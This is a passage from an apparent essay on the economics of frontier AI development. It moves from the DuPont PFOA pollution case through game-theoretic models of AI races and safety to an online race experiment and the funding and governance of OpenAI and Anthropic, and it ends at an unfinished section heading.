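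Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, measured these effects in the case of the chemical company DuPont. From 1951, DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon, the non-stick coating, at a plant in West Virginia. PFOA is one of the "forever chemicals", or PFAS, which hardly break down in nature. Lawsuits later forced DuPont to hand over thousands of internal documents, which Shapira and Zingales used to reconstruct a decision its executives made in May 1984.

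By then DuPont's scientists knew that PFOA was toxic to animals, persisted in the environment and built up in human blood. In 1981, after its supplier 3M reported birth defects in rats, DuPont monitored the babies of seven pregnant employees who worked with the chemical. Two were born with defects of the eyes and nostrils. The company moved women out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the neighbours. In 1984 its employees quietly collected tap water from their homes and nearby public fountains, and the samples contained PFOA.

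DuPont executives met to choose among giving up PFOA, keeping it and cutting emissions, or keeping it and doing nothing. They understood that the company's medical and legal departments wanted to give it up. They decided to keep it and do nothing, and DuPont went on to more than double production.

A memo from the meeting put the price of an incinerator for the waste at $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales converted everything into 1984 values:

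- The profits from making Teflon with PFOA were worth about $1.1 billion.
- Cutting the emissions would have cost $18.8 million.
- The harm to health came to at least $369 million. This counts only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts, and leaves out all damage to the environment.
- The penalties that DuPont paid between 1997 and 2017, more than $1.1 billion at face value, were worth only about $100 million, because most of them came more than twenty years after the decision.

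The incinerator was clearly worth building for society, because even if it had prevented only a tenth of the harm, the benefit would have been nearly twice the cost. This calculation leaves out what Teflon's users gained beyond the price, but they would have had their pans with or without an incinerator. For DuPont's shareholders, spending $18.8 million to avoid a $100 million penalty made sense only if the chance of having to pay it was above about 19%.

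Shapira and Zingales think that in 1984 the chance of DuPont having to pay looked much lower than 19%. DuPont paid only after a run of luck for its victims. Their lawyer specialised in defending chemical companies. DuPont's managers wrote carelessly in emails that they did not realise a court could obtain. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The victims' lawyers spent settlement money on an enormous health study, paying residents $400 each to take part. If each of these events had an even chance, all four together had a chance of about 6%. That figure is somewhat too low, since another lawyer might have caught DuPont another way. Better evidence of weak enforcement comes from 1991, when the US Environmental Protection Agency offered chemical companies an amnesty and they sent in 11,000 reports of risks, four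 times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

Nobody knows what odds the executives had in mind, or whether they thought in odds at all. The 1984 memo recorded a consensus that PFOA was not a health hazard at low levels of long-term exposure, so some of them may have believed that the water was safe. But they did little to find out. A polluter can benefit from leaving the question unstudied, because that prolongs doubt about what causes an illness, and the doubt protects the company. When DuPont's scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

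The delay also protected DuPont's directors. By 2003, when the national press took up the story, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired, and the coverage did not link the other ten to the scandal. In 1984 most of the board could earn bonuses that depended on the company's earnings. An incinerator would have reduced those earnings immediately, while the lawsuits it might have prevented would be left to later directors.

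PFAS settlements continued in 2026. *US says chemical maker Chemours to pay $450M* (Daly, 2026) reported that in June Chemours, a company that DuPont spun off, agreed to penalties and clean-up work worth about $450 million over discharges in three states. *Chemours, DuPont, Corteva Settle North Carolina 'Forever Chemicals' Claims for $455M* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported another settlement, for $455 million, in September. These settlements cover more than the West Virginia plant's PFOA, but even if all $905 million resulted from the 1984 decision, it would have been worth less than $20 million in 1984 at the interest rate Shapira and Zingales used for the earlier penalties. Including that amount would lower the chance of being caught at which polluting became unprofitable only from 19% to about 16%.

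DuPont could afford its penalties and was protected mainly by secrecy and time. An AI company that caused a sudden catastrophe would have neither protection, especially if its leaders had publicly predicted the disaster, but the damages would far exceed what it could pay. Slower harms, such as a gradual loss of human control over institutions, would be more like the PFOA case, because people would argue for years about which company, if any, was to blame.

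### If the owners would die too

A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the company's owners too, but each owner's share of the harm would be one life out of about eight billion. A 0.1% chance of such a catastrophe amounts to eight million expected deaths. According to Shapira and Zingales, the Environmental Protection Agency valued a statistical life at $9.1 million in 2009, a figure meant to reflect what people will pay to avoid small risks. At that rate, avoiding a 0.1% chance of one's own death is worth $9,100. A founder could value their own life a thousand times more highly than that and still gain from a launch that earned them $10 million.

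*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers that would each lose D in a catastrophe. Deploying costs I, and π is the probability that all goes well. A developer that fully counts its own loss should deploy only for a prize above [I + (1 − π)D] / π. For society, 2D replaces D because the catastrophe ruins both developers, so the prize has to be larger. Including the losses of billions of other people would make the gap far larger.

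These calculations assume that the owners are selfish, but many people care whether humanity survives. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, argues that even people who care may gain by continuing. In one of its examples, a person must either deploy the largest AI model yet or try to cancel the project. This person thinks there is a 1% chance that the model will threaten humanity, and values humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as their own career. The expected loss from deploying is therefore less than a tenth of a career, while cancelling would damage that career badly, so the person deploys. In another example, a customer chooses an AI lawyer for $100 over a human one for $10,000, despite believing that such systems are slowly taking power from people, because one customer's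 choice makes so little difference.

The expected harm from deploying looks smaller still if other people would create the risk anyway. Suppose the person with the large model is 90% sure that somebody else will deploy one just as dangerous. Her decision to deploy then adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to the danger. Whether rivals would go ahead depends on how they compete.

The argument relies on the added risk being small, but the risk can look smaller than it is when it is spread over a series of launches. Ten launches that each carry a 1% risk carry a combined risk of nearly 10%. By the same person's valuation, her expected loss from all ten could equal almost a whole career, and she has only one career to protect. The trade-off is therefore close to even over the series, although it looked lopsided at each launch.

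It also relies on the disaster coming late enough for her to enjoy the reward. AI Impacts expected a gap of decades in many scenarios, but Dario Amodei's warning in September 2026 was about the next 6 to 12 months. A bonus is worth much less to someone who expects to have so little time to spend it.

The argument also does not fit everybody equally well. AI Impacts supports its claim about people's priorities by observing that they rarely give much of their wealth to poorer strangers. That is true of most people, but the founders of AI companies say they care unusually strongly about humanity's future, and several are already so rich that another billion dollars would hardly change their lives. They are also harder to replace than a customer or a junior engineer. If the head of the leading company cancels a model, it may be months before anyone else has an equally dangerous one.

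## How competition affects speed and safety

When the leading AI company cancels a dangerous model, its rivals may use the time to catch up, or they may slow down because the leader is no longer pulling ahead. Researchers have built several mathematical models of this choice. In most, firms racing for a prize go faster and take more risk than they would under a limit that bound them all. The models differ on whether firms could slow down without such a limit.

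### Patent races and AI races

Economists studied races long before frontier AI existed, mostly races for patents, in which the first firm to make a discovery wins the exclusive right to sell it. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, surveyed this work and found no single answer to whether more competition means more research. If a patent keeps imitators out, a firm in a crowded market often has more to gain from an invention than a monopolist does, because the monopolist's profits from the new product partly replace profits it already had. If anybody can copy the invention, extra competitors usually discourage research, since each firm expects a smaller share of the proceeds.

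How hard firms compete also depends on how far ahead the leader is. In models where enough spending guarantees success, firms compete hardest when they are level, and one that falls far enough behind gives up. Where luck plays a larger part, the firm that is behind may spend more than the leader to catch up.

A firm that loses a patent race wastes its research budget, but in the AI race modelled in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the winner can harm everyone. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the first AI. The project then succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster for all the teams. The teams' enmity, e, is how much they mind losing. At 0, a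 team doesn't care who builds a safe AI, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Skimping a little on safety improves a team's chance of beating its rivals, but it also makes disaster a little likelier in the cases where the team would have won anyway. These two effects balance at

safety = μ / (e × n)

where n is the number of teams and μ is the highest capability a team could have. (When the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution.) With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams take full precautions and there is no disaster. Five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the five disliked losing to one another half as much, it would be 20%.

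Disaster becomes more likely in this race as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams and the same numbers, the paper's formulas give a 33% chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each also knows the other's. A team has reason to take risks with safety if it knows that it is weak or that its rival is close behind.

However, adding teams can make the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that this happens when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

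### Racing for a prize that is not worth having

Safety precautions can slow a team down, and they use up researchers and chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

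In the model, a firm can expect to be better off for having built AGI only if the market is smaller than a critical size. Above that size, building AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that builds it first, but firms still race to build it. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

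In a hypothetical example, two firms can build AGI, which is worth 100 to whichever gets there first. Building it carries a 20% chance of a catastrophe, in which each firm would lose 600 no matter who caused it.

- If neither firm builds AGI, each gets 0.
- The firm that builds it can expect an 80% chance of 100 and a 20% chance of losing 600, which comes to −40.
- A firm that stays out while its rival builds can expect −120.
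- A firm that races, and wins half the time, can expect 40 − 120, or −80.

Both firms would rather nobody built AGI, but each does better by racing than by staying out while the other races. The expected loss of 120 is the same either way, so only the prize affects the choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar result for two developers deciding when to deploy, and uses the name "suicide region" for the conditions in which they rush to deploy at an expected loss.

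The cancellation depends on the rival being just as dangerous alone. If one firm's withdrawal eased the pressure on the other enough to cut the risk from 20% to 12%, staying out would be worth −72, which is better than racing. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether a leader who says "if we stop, somebody else will do it" is right about what that other developer would do, and how carefully.

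Bueno de Mesquita concludes that a firm caught in such a race may ask for industry-wide rules out of self-interest, even if it has no wish to shut out newcomers, because a limit on everyone relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety. This is a third possible explanation for the warnings, besides public spirit and regulatory capture, and it fits a chief executive who lobbies for a common limit while spending billions on the next model.

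According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. When there are only a few firms, more chips can make AGI safer, because each firm has enough to put toward both speed and precautions.

### What a month of delay costs one firm

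In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) expressed these pressures in months and percentages. His model covers the period between the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers. A catastrophe at any one firm destroys what all of them have.

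The danger at any moment is a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens if it has not happened already. Delay gives safety researchers longer to learn, which makes every later model less dangerous, but it also means people spend longer living with the dangerous models that already exist. If safety research taught nothing, slowing down would only add to the danger, and no firm in the model would have a reason to do it.

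Let V be the hazard that one more month of delay would remove if every firm took it. Gan's condition for a firm to accept that month follows from one gain and two losses:

1. **The hazard it removes.** With N equally dangerous firms, each is responsible for one Nth of the industry's hazard. A firm that delays by itself therefore removes V/N.
2. **The time it loses.** Everything the firm hopes to earn comes a month later. That costs it r, the monthly discount rate, as a share of its value.
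3. **The odds it loses.** The firm also becomes less likely to win the commercial prize for leading the industry. Let k measure how much the prize depends on arriving early: each month's lead multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by e^k, where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. Among level firms, each has a 1/N chance of winning, and a month's delay reduces it at a rate of k(N − 1)/N². If s is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, the firm loses k(N − 1)s/N of its value.

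The firm accepts the delay if the gain is at least as large as the losses:

V/N ≥ r + k(N − 1)s/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)s

A common rule, meaning one limit that binds every competing firm at once, changes the calculation. All the firms slow down together, so the industry gets the benefit of the whole of V, and nobody's odds of winning change. The only cost left is the wait, and the industry should accept the month if

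V ≥ r

Gan assumes three firms, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, and a prize worth half of what the industry stands to gain. He sets k at 0.075, so a firm a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning instead of 33%. A racing firm then waits another month only if waiting would cut the hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, 0.25 points would be enough. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of the difference, and the externality accounts for another 0.5, since each firm counts only its own third of the hazard.

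A higher bar for waiting means a faster race. Gan calculated how fast, and how dangerous, the period would be in several cases:

| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three firms under the best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| The same, but delaying by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
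| Two firms racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four firms racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The best common rule nearly halts research. The period still ends, because computing power in the model doubles every six months and even a tiny share of it eventually becomes large. For the same reason, modest restraint delays the end only slightly. Cutting research from 50% to 25% of computing power delays it by about four months.

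"Best" here means best for the firms. Like the firm in the earlier example of a model launch, they leave out both the harm to outsiders and the benefit to customers.

Gan finds that extra firms make the race worse, but his experiment differs from the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. They split a fixed pool of resources, whereas each firm in Gan's experiment brings its own computing power. Gan also assumes that the total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of firms. If each new firm adds its own hazard instead, firms may race a little less hard, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculated, up to five firms.

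Safety work alone does not remove the incentive to hurry. If every firm had to spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%, partly because the firms would respond by moving from 50% to 75% research. Adding a common rule on pace would lower the chance to 4%. Gan therefore does not expect the race to slow under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 and which sets no limit on speed.

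### What Gan's numbers depend on

The 18 months, the 75% and the three firms come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios, and are not forecasts. Gan assumed that racing firms spend half their computing on capability research, and then chose the value of k that would make them do so. His results are therefore not evidence that the real contest is that strong. But if firms did race this hard despite so large a risk, impatience and indifference to their rivals' losses could not explain it alone, because those two together would make a firm refuse to wait only if waiting reduced the hazard by less than 0.75 points. In the model, only the contest could explain the rest.

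The share of the danger attributed to competition also depends on which cause Gan removes first. If he first removes the reward for arriving early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If he first makes each firm count all the hazard that its own research creates, the chance falls to 33%, and only the remaining 39% of the improvement is attributed to competition. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, since a firm that counts a third of the hazard will accept three times as much of it for the same advantage.

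The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, removing the contest first achieves 69% of the improvement. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest's share is 44%, so the externality becomes the larger cause. The common rule also helps less, because it reduces the risk from 25% to about 4%. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of k makes Gan's firms settle at 50% research, because they would go faster than that even without a prize.

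People who think the risk is a few percent can therefore accept the logic of the inequality and still reject most of the numbers. The direction of the result is more robust, since in every case he reports, firms race faster than a common rule would allow.

### One careful firm, or full publication

Gan also calculated the effect of one firm slowing down alone. If one of the three cuts its research to the level set by the best common rule, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction in risk is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three firms.

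An 18-point cut in the chance of catastrophe is an enormous benefit by any ordinary standard, and someone who cared mainly about humanity might well choose it. But by Gan's formulas, the firm's chance of winning the prize and leading the industry would fall from a third to about 1%. Investors, staff and directors would have to accept that, and any of them could object that the race was continuing without the firm.

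The rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. When one of the three firms drops back, each of the other two becomes more likely to win. If the prize is large, a likely winner has more to lose in a catastrophe and less to gain from another month's lead, so it slows down. But a month's lead also matters more in a contest between two firms than in one among three, and if the prize is small, this effect dominates and the rivals speed up. Gan's main case is exactly on the boundary between these outcomes, where rivals do not respond to slight restraint by one firm. A delay of a few weeks, like the one Anthropic announced for its next model in November, is closer to slight restraint than to the near-halt in his calculation.

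University of Chicago researchers Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn are more hopeful. In their model, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving slowly and investing in safety leads its competitors to slow down as well, and sometimes everyone ends up better off, including the firm that went first. This depends largely on competitors believing the commitment. If they suspect that the firm will speed up again as soon as it is behind, they have no reason to slow down.

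In Gan's model, having every firm publish its capability findings immediately slows the race as much as a common rule does, without limiting any firm's speed. No firm could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each firm's research would also move all the others forward and bring their shared danger closer, so each would weigh the whole hazard against its own impatience. The first effect is close to the older finding in Gilbert's survey that competitors have less reason to invest in an invention that anyone can copy.

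Open releases work much less neatly in practice than in Gan's model. Firms publish late, which gives them a head start, and keep some research secret. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. A firm would have to trust that all the others were publishing everything, and it would be most tempted to hold back a good idea when no other firm had secrets.

### When firms might slow down on their own

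At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that it would be better for the world, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask why firms that would all rather stop find it so hard to do so.

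In Gan's model, firms choose a pace once and keep it. Real companies watch one another and adjust, and they can make restraint profitable if each slows down for as long as the other does and threatens to race if the other cheats. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can change speed at any time, from a full stop to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what that knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may grow as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety knowledge.

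How fast the firms develop the technology depends on how large the hazard is compared with the profits from going faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of development at top speed raises a firm's own profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%. Suppose also that safety advances at half the top speed, and that the hazard is constant once development outpaces safety. Each firm's profits then grow by about 10% a year if both go at top speed, and by about 5% if both keep pace with safety.

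- **Below a hazard of 5% a year,** both firms race. Racing adds five points of growth for each of them even when the other races too, which is worth more than the risk.
- **Between 5% and 10%,** either outcome can last. Both firms would be better off pacing, and each will do so if it expects the other to. But if a firm expects its rival to race whatever happens, it should race as well, since slowing down would cost it ten points of growth.
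- **Above 10%,** racing forever is no longer stable. Even against a rival that always races, a firm in the lead would gain by slowing to the safe pace for a while.

Selfish firms handle a technology more carefully the more dangerous it is. But they consider only the danger to their own profits, so in the example a 4% yearly chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone would not slow either firm. The middle band is the most interesting for policy because the firms there need only a reason to trust each other.

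Firms that have already gone far beyond what safety knowledge can handle may also keep racing in conditions where they would otherwise have paced themselves. If they stopped, they would lose growth during a long wait at their current level and still face the hazard of the models they had already built. This result is worrying for anyone who hopes that firms will slow down when the danger becomes obvious, because by then waiting may look worse than continuing.

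Fudenberg and Koh are much more optimistic than Gan about very dangerous technology, and their assumptions explain a good part of the difference. In their model, firms can respond when a rival cheats, and they have a completely safe pace to return to. In Gan's model, every pace carries some risk, and firms cannot react to one another. Real companies can react, but nobody has yet found a pace that is known to be safe.

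### Hidden capabilities

A firm's threat to race if a rival cheats works only if the firm can detect the cheating. Companies know far more than their competitors do about their own unreleased models, such as the one OpenAI used to solve a Millennium Prize problem.

Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. One firm can then race in secret while the other keeps to the safe pace. If the delay is one year and safety advances at half the top speed, the racing firm gains a lead worth half a year of development before its rival notices. The rival can then start racing too, but it cannot go faster than the first firm, so it never closes the gap.

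When the hazard is in the middle range, firms can therefore keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. When the hazard is lower, they can't keep pacing at all, and when it is higher, they can do so however long the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm could benefit from letting an embedded evaluator, an outside tester with employee-like access to its models, report on its progress, because a rival that can see this progress has less reason to fear a secret sprint.

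Their earlier paper models firms that can never restart once they stop. If each firm learns quickly that its rival has stopped, both stop in time to avoid disaster. If they learn slowly, stopping first isn't worth the risk, and in some outcomes neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Firms may also doubt that a rival would ever stop. If they have little trust in each other, they always race to disaster. If they have a lot of trust, two sensible firms are very unlikely to do so. With moderate trust, they might stop immediately or never.

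At that moderate level, better monitoring can at first do harm. A firm that will hear quickly about a rival's stop may prefer to let the rival stop first and gain a little ground in the meantime, but if both firms wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes safe again only when monitoring is faster still. A small improvement in transparency may therefore have no effect or do harm where a large one would work.

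Armstrong and colleagues found that information made a race more dangerous, which seems to contradict the case for openness, but the teams in their analysis act only once. They can use what they know about a rival's strength to decide how much risk to take, and cannot later reward its restraint or respond to its cheating. A repeated game looks more realistic for companies that release several models a year, unless a single breakthrough could decide the race before anyone had time to respond.

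### A race between online volunteers

All these models assume that people in a race calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put real people into a simple race. They recruited participants online, paired them, and told each to act as a company developing a technology. The analysis covers 338 people.

In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also gave a higher immediate payoff, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it, so the average race had nine. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and the two split it if they were level.

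Only players who won or tied could lose all their earnings to a setback. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players could see each other's last move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected fewer Unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people with a greater appetite for risk to choose Unsafe more often. But the 60% and 90% groups behaved almost identically, and a standard test of risk appetite did not significantly predict participants' choices. The researchers added the 10% group afterwards to test their model's prediction that behaviour would differ more at low risk.

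The rules of the game may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. Two players who always chose Safe would split the prize and get 50 each. If one of them chose Unsafe just once in a nine-round race, that player would win all 100 but face a 10% risk of a setback in the most dangerous group and about 7% in the middle one, which is a good bet in either case. Even a severe penalty for always choosing Unsafe did little to discourage players from choosing it slightly more often than their opponents.

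After their main predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions made after the first round. The clearest was imitation. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

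The effect in the paper's title, falling behind, is less certain. Among pairs who had both just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step of a player's lead, so players who were behind took more risks. But this result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It also depended on the players' previous choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again rose slightly with their lead. The researchers looked for these correlations after seeing the data, and they say the correlations should not be read as causal.

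The imitation is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's claim that racing and pacing can each sustain themselves, since people who copy their rivals will all stay careful or all turn reckless. However, players in all three groups often chose Unsafe, even though every move was visible.

Strangers playing an online game for small sums are also very different from the board of an AI company. The risk in the experiment was private, in that one player's setback did not harm the other. A player who chose Safe throughout could therefore lose only the prize through the opponent's recklessness. In a race towards a catastrophe, careful firms suffer along with careless ones, which reduces the reward for care. A shared risk might therefore have made the players more reckless, as Dziuda's explanation of why firms keep racing would imply. It might also have made them more cautious, because some people who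 will gamble with their own winnings hesitate to gamble with a stranger's.

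## How the need for capital changes who controls the firm

The volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's race could play Safe without raising money. A frontier AI company has to raise far more than its founders own before it can train its next model, and its funders want something in return, such as a share of the profits, a vote, or a contract to sell it chips. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with legal structures meant to stop investors from running them. Both rebuilt those structures as their costs grew, which increased investors' formal power at one company and reduced it at the other.

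### From computing power to the next model

Anthropic had to publish its finances to sell shares, so its figures show most clearly how computing costs create pressure to release products.

Larger models need more computing power, and Anthropic orders it years ahead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes its figure from the amended prospectus of 10 November. The figure covers everything the company has promised to buy or lease, most of it computing. Zvi Mowshowitz, reading the October version, put the computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Under some contracts, it may have to pay for capacity it doesn't use.

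Commitments on this scale require outside money. Nolan (2026) reports that Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion in April 2026, with $10 billion provided immediately and the rest dependent on milestones. Microsoft had committed $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion a few months earlier. The share listing in November brought in much more. Zinner (2026) calculates in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company sold nearly $120 billion of shares, including $26 billion in a private sale to seven technology companies. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold.

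Each source of money creates a claim on Anthropic's future income. Shareholders will get a return only if the company grows, and they cannot demand their $83 a share back if it doesn't, while the companies that rent it computers can demand payment every month regardless. Some companies are in both groups. Broadcom, for example, supplies Anthropic with equipment, offers to finance part of the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November.

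Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's sales for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. Its commitments due between October 2027 and the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year. To pay them out of sales, Anthropic would have to sell about 1.7 times as much as it does now, and that would leave nothing to pay researchers.

The revenue depends on having a competitive model, because customers can switch. Anthropic's sales grew by 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz calls a disappointment, though it would be astonishing in almost any other industry. He links it to several Claude models that users disliked and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although Astra came out only in September and summer may be a slow season. He also reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's central business plan is to "close the loop", or have AI build better AI, and that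 the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. On his reading, the company told investors that its success depended on the same development that had prompted the summer's calls for pacing.

However, Anthropic has more room than these figures suggest. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand before the listing. With the $117 billion, it would have about $248 billion, enough to cover the commitments until roughly the spring of 2029 even if it sold nothing, though it would have other bills too. Delaying one model by several months would be expensive but affordable, while stopping permanently would eventually bankrupt the company.

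Anthropic also chose to take on these commitments. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can pay its bills if demand disappoints. But he said that with too little capacity it could lose customers to competitors. The company has still promised $900 billion, so even its low-growth scenario must involve enormous growth.

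### OpenAI from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI went through the same process earlier and with less planning. In December 2018, three years after its backers pledged $1 billion, Elon Musk emailed its leaders that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Musk had left the board that February. OpenAI published the email in March 2024, after he sued.

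Few donors can give billions of dollars a year, so in 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company that its nonprofit controlled. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive, and it had no duty to maximise anyone's profit. The company advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, without getting a seat on the board.

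OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it, but he was back within days. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, attributes his return to an employee revolt and pressure from investors, and notes that most of the directors who had removed him then left. More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. If they had gone, the directors would have kept full legal control of a company with hardly any staff, and its computers would have belonged to Microsoft, its new rival.

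The episode shows that a board may be unable to use a legal power if the people and suppliers the company depends on can leave together. It is not an example of a board trying to stop a dangerous product, because an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal.

Staff shareholdings may have contributed to the revolt. When the board dismissed Altman, investors were arranging to buy shares from employees in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Employees had other reasons to sign, including loyalty to Altman and anger at a dismissal that nobody had properly explained, so there is no way to tell how many signed for the money. The sums have since become much larger, and in October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in a single sale. Employees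 who hope to sell shares in the next one have a reason to dislike any director who might delay a product. But many employees with shares also signed the *Pacing the Frontier* petition in July 2026, so owning shares doesn't make everybody favour speed.

By 2025 OpenAI's investors were no longer willing to treat their money as a donation. SoftBank, the Japanese firm leading a $40 billion investment that spring, disclosed that the amount could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. In October OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit with a stated public purpose. The restructuring removed the caps on profit and gave 26% of the shares to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors received the rest.

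The foundation kept more power than investors might have wished. Stokel-Walker reports that, under an agreement with California's attorney general, it can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, thinks these terms protect the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants.

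Aprill worries that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also has its own financial interest. At the $852 billion valuation given in June by SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, a 26% stake would be worth about $220 billion, and a 10% fall in the share price would cost the foundation $22 billion it could have spent on charity. A few directors are more detached. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as an observer without a vote.

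Musk challenged this whole development in court, arguing that OpenAI had taken his donations for a charitable purpose and then turned itself into a business for private gain. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, and it went ahead seven months later. In November 2026 Stokel-Walker still described the 2025 structure as the one in force, so the suit had not undone it by then. Musk is a less convincing defender of the original mission because he had told OpenAI how much money it would need and by 2025 owned a competitor.

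OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted that OpenAI would publish its prospectus before Anthropic's sale, but Altman then ruled out a sale in 2026, citing safety work. If safety was the real reason, OpenAI gave up a chance to raise money for its sake, at least for a while. But private investors had been supplying OpenAI with tens of billions of dollars, so waiting probably hurt it much less than it would have hurt a company with no other source of capital.

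### Anthropic's five kinds of share

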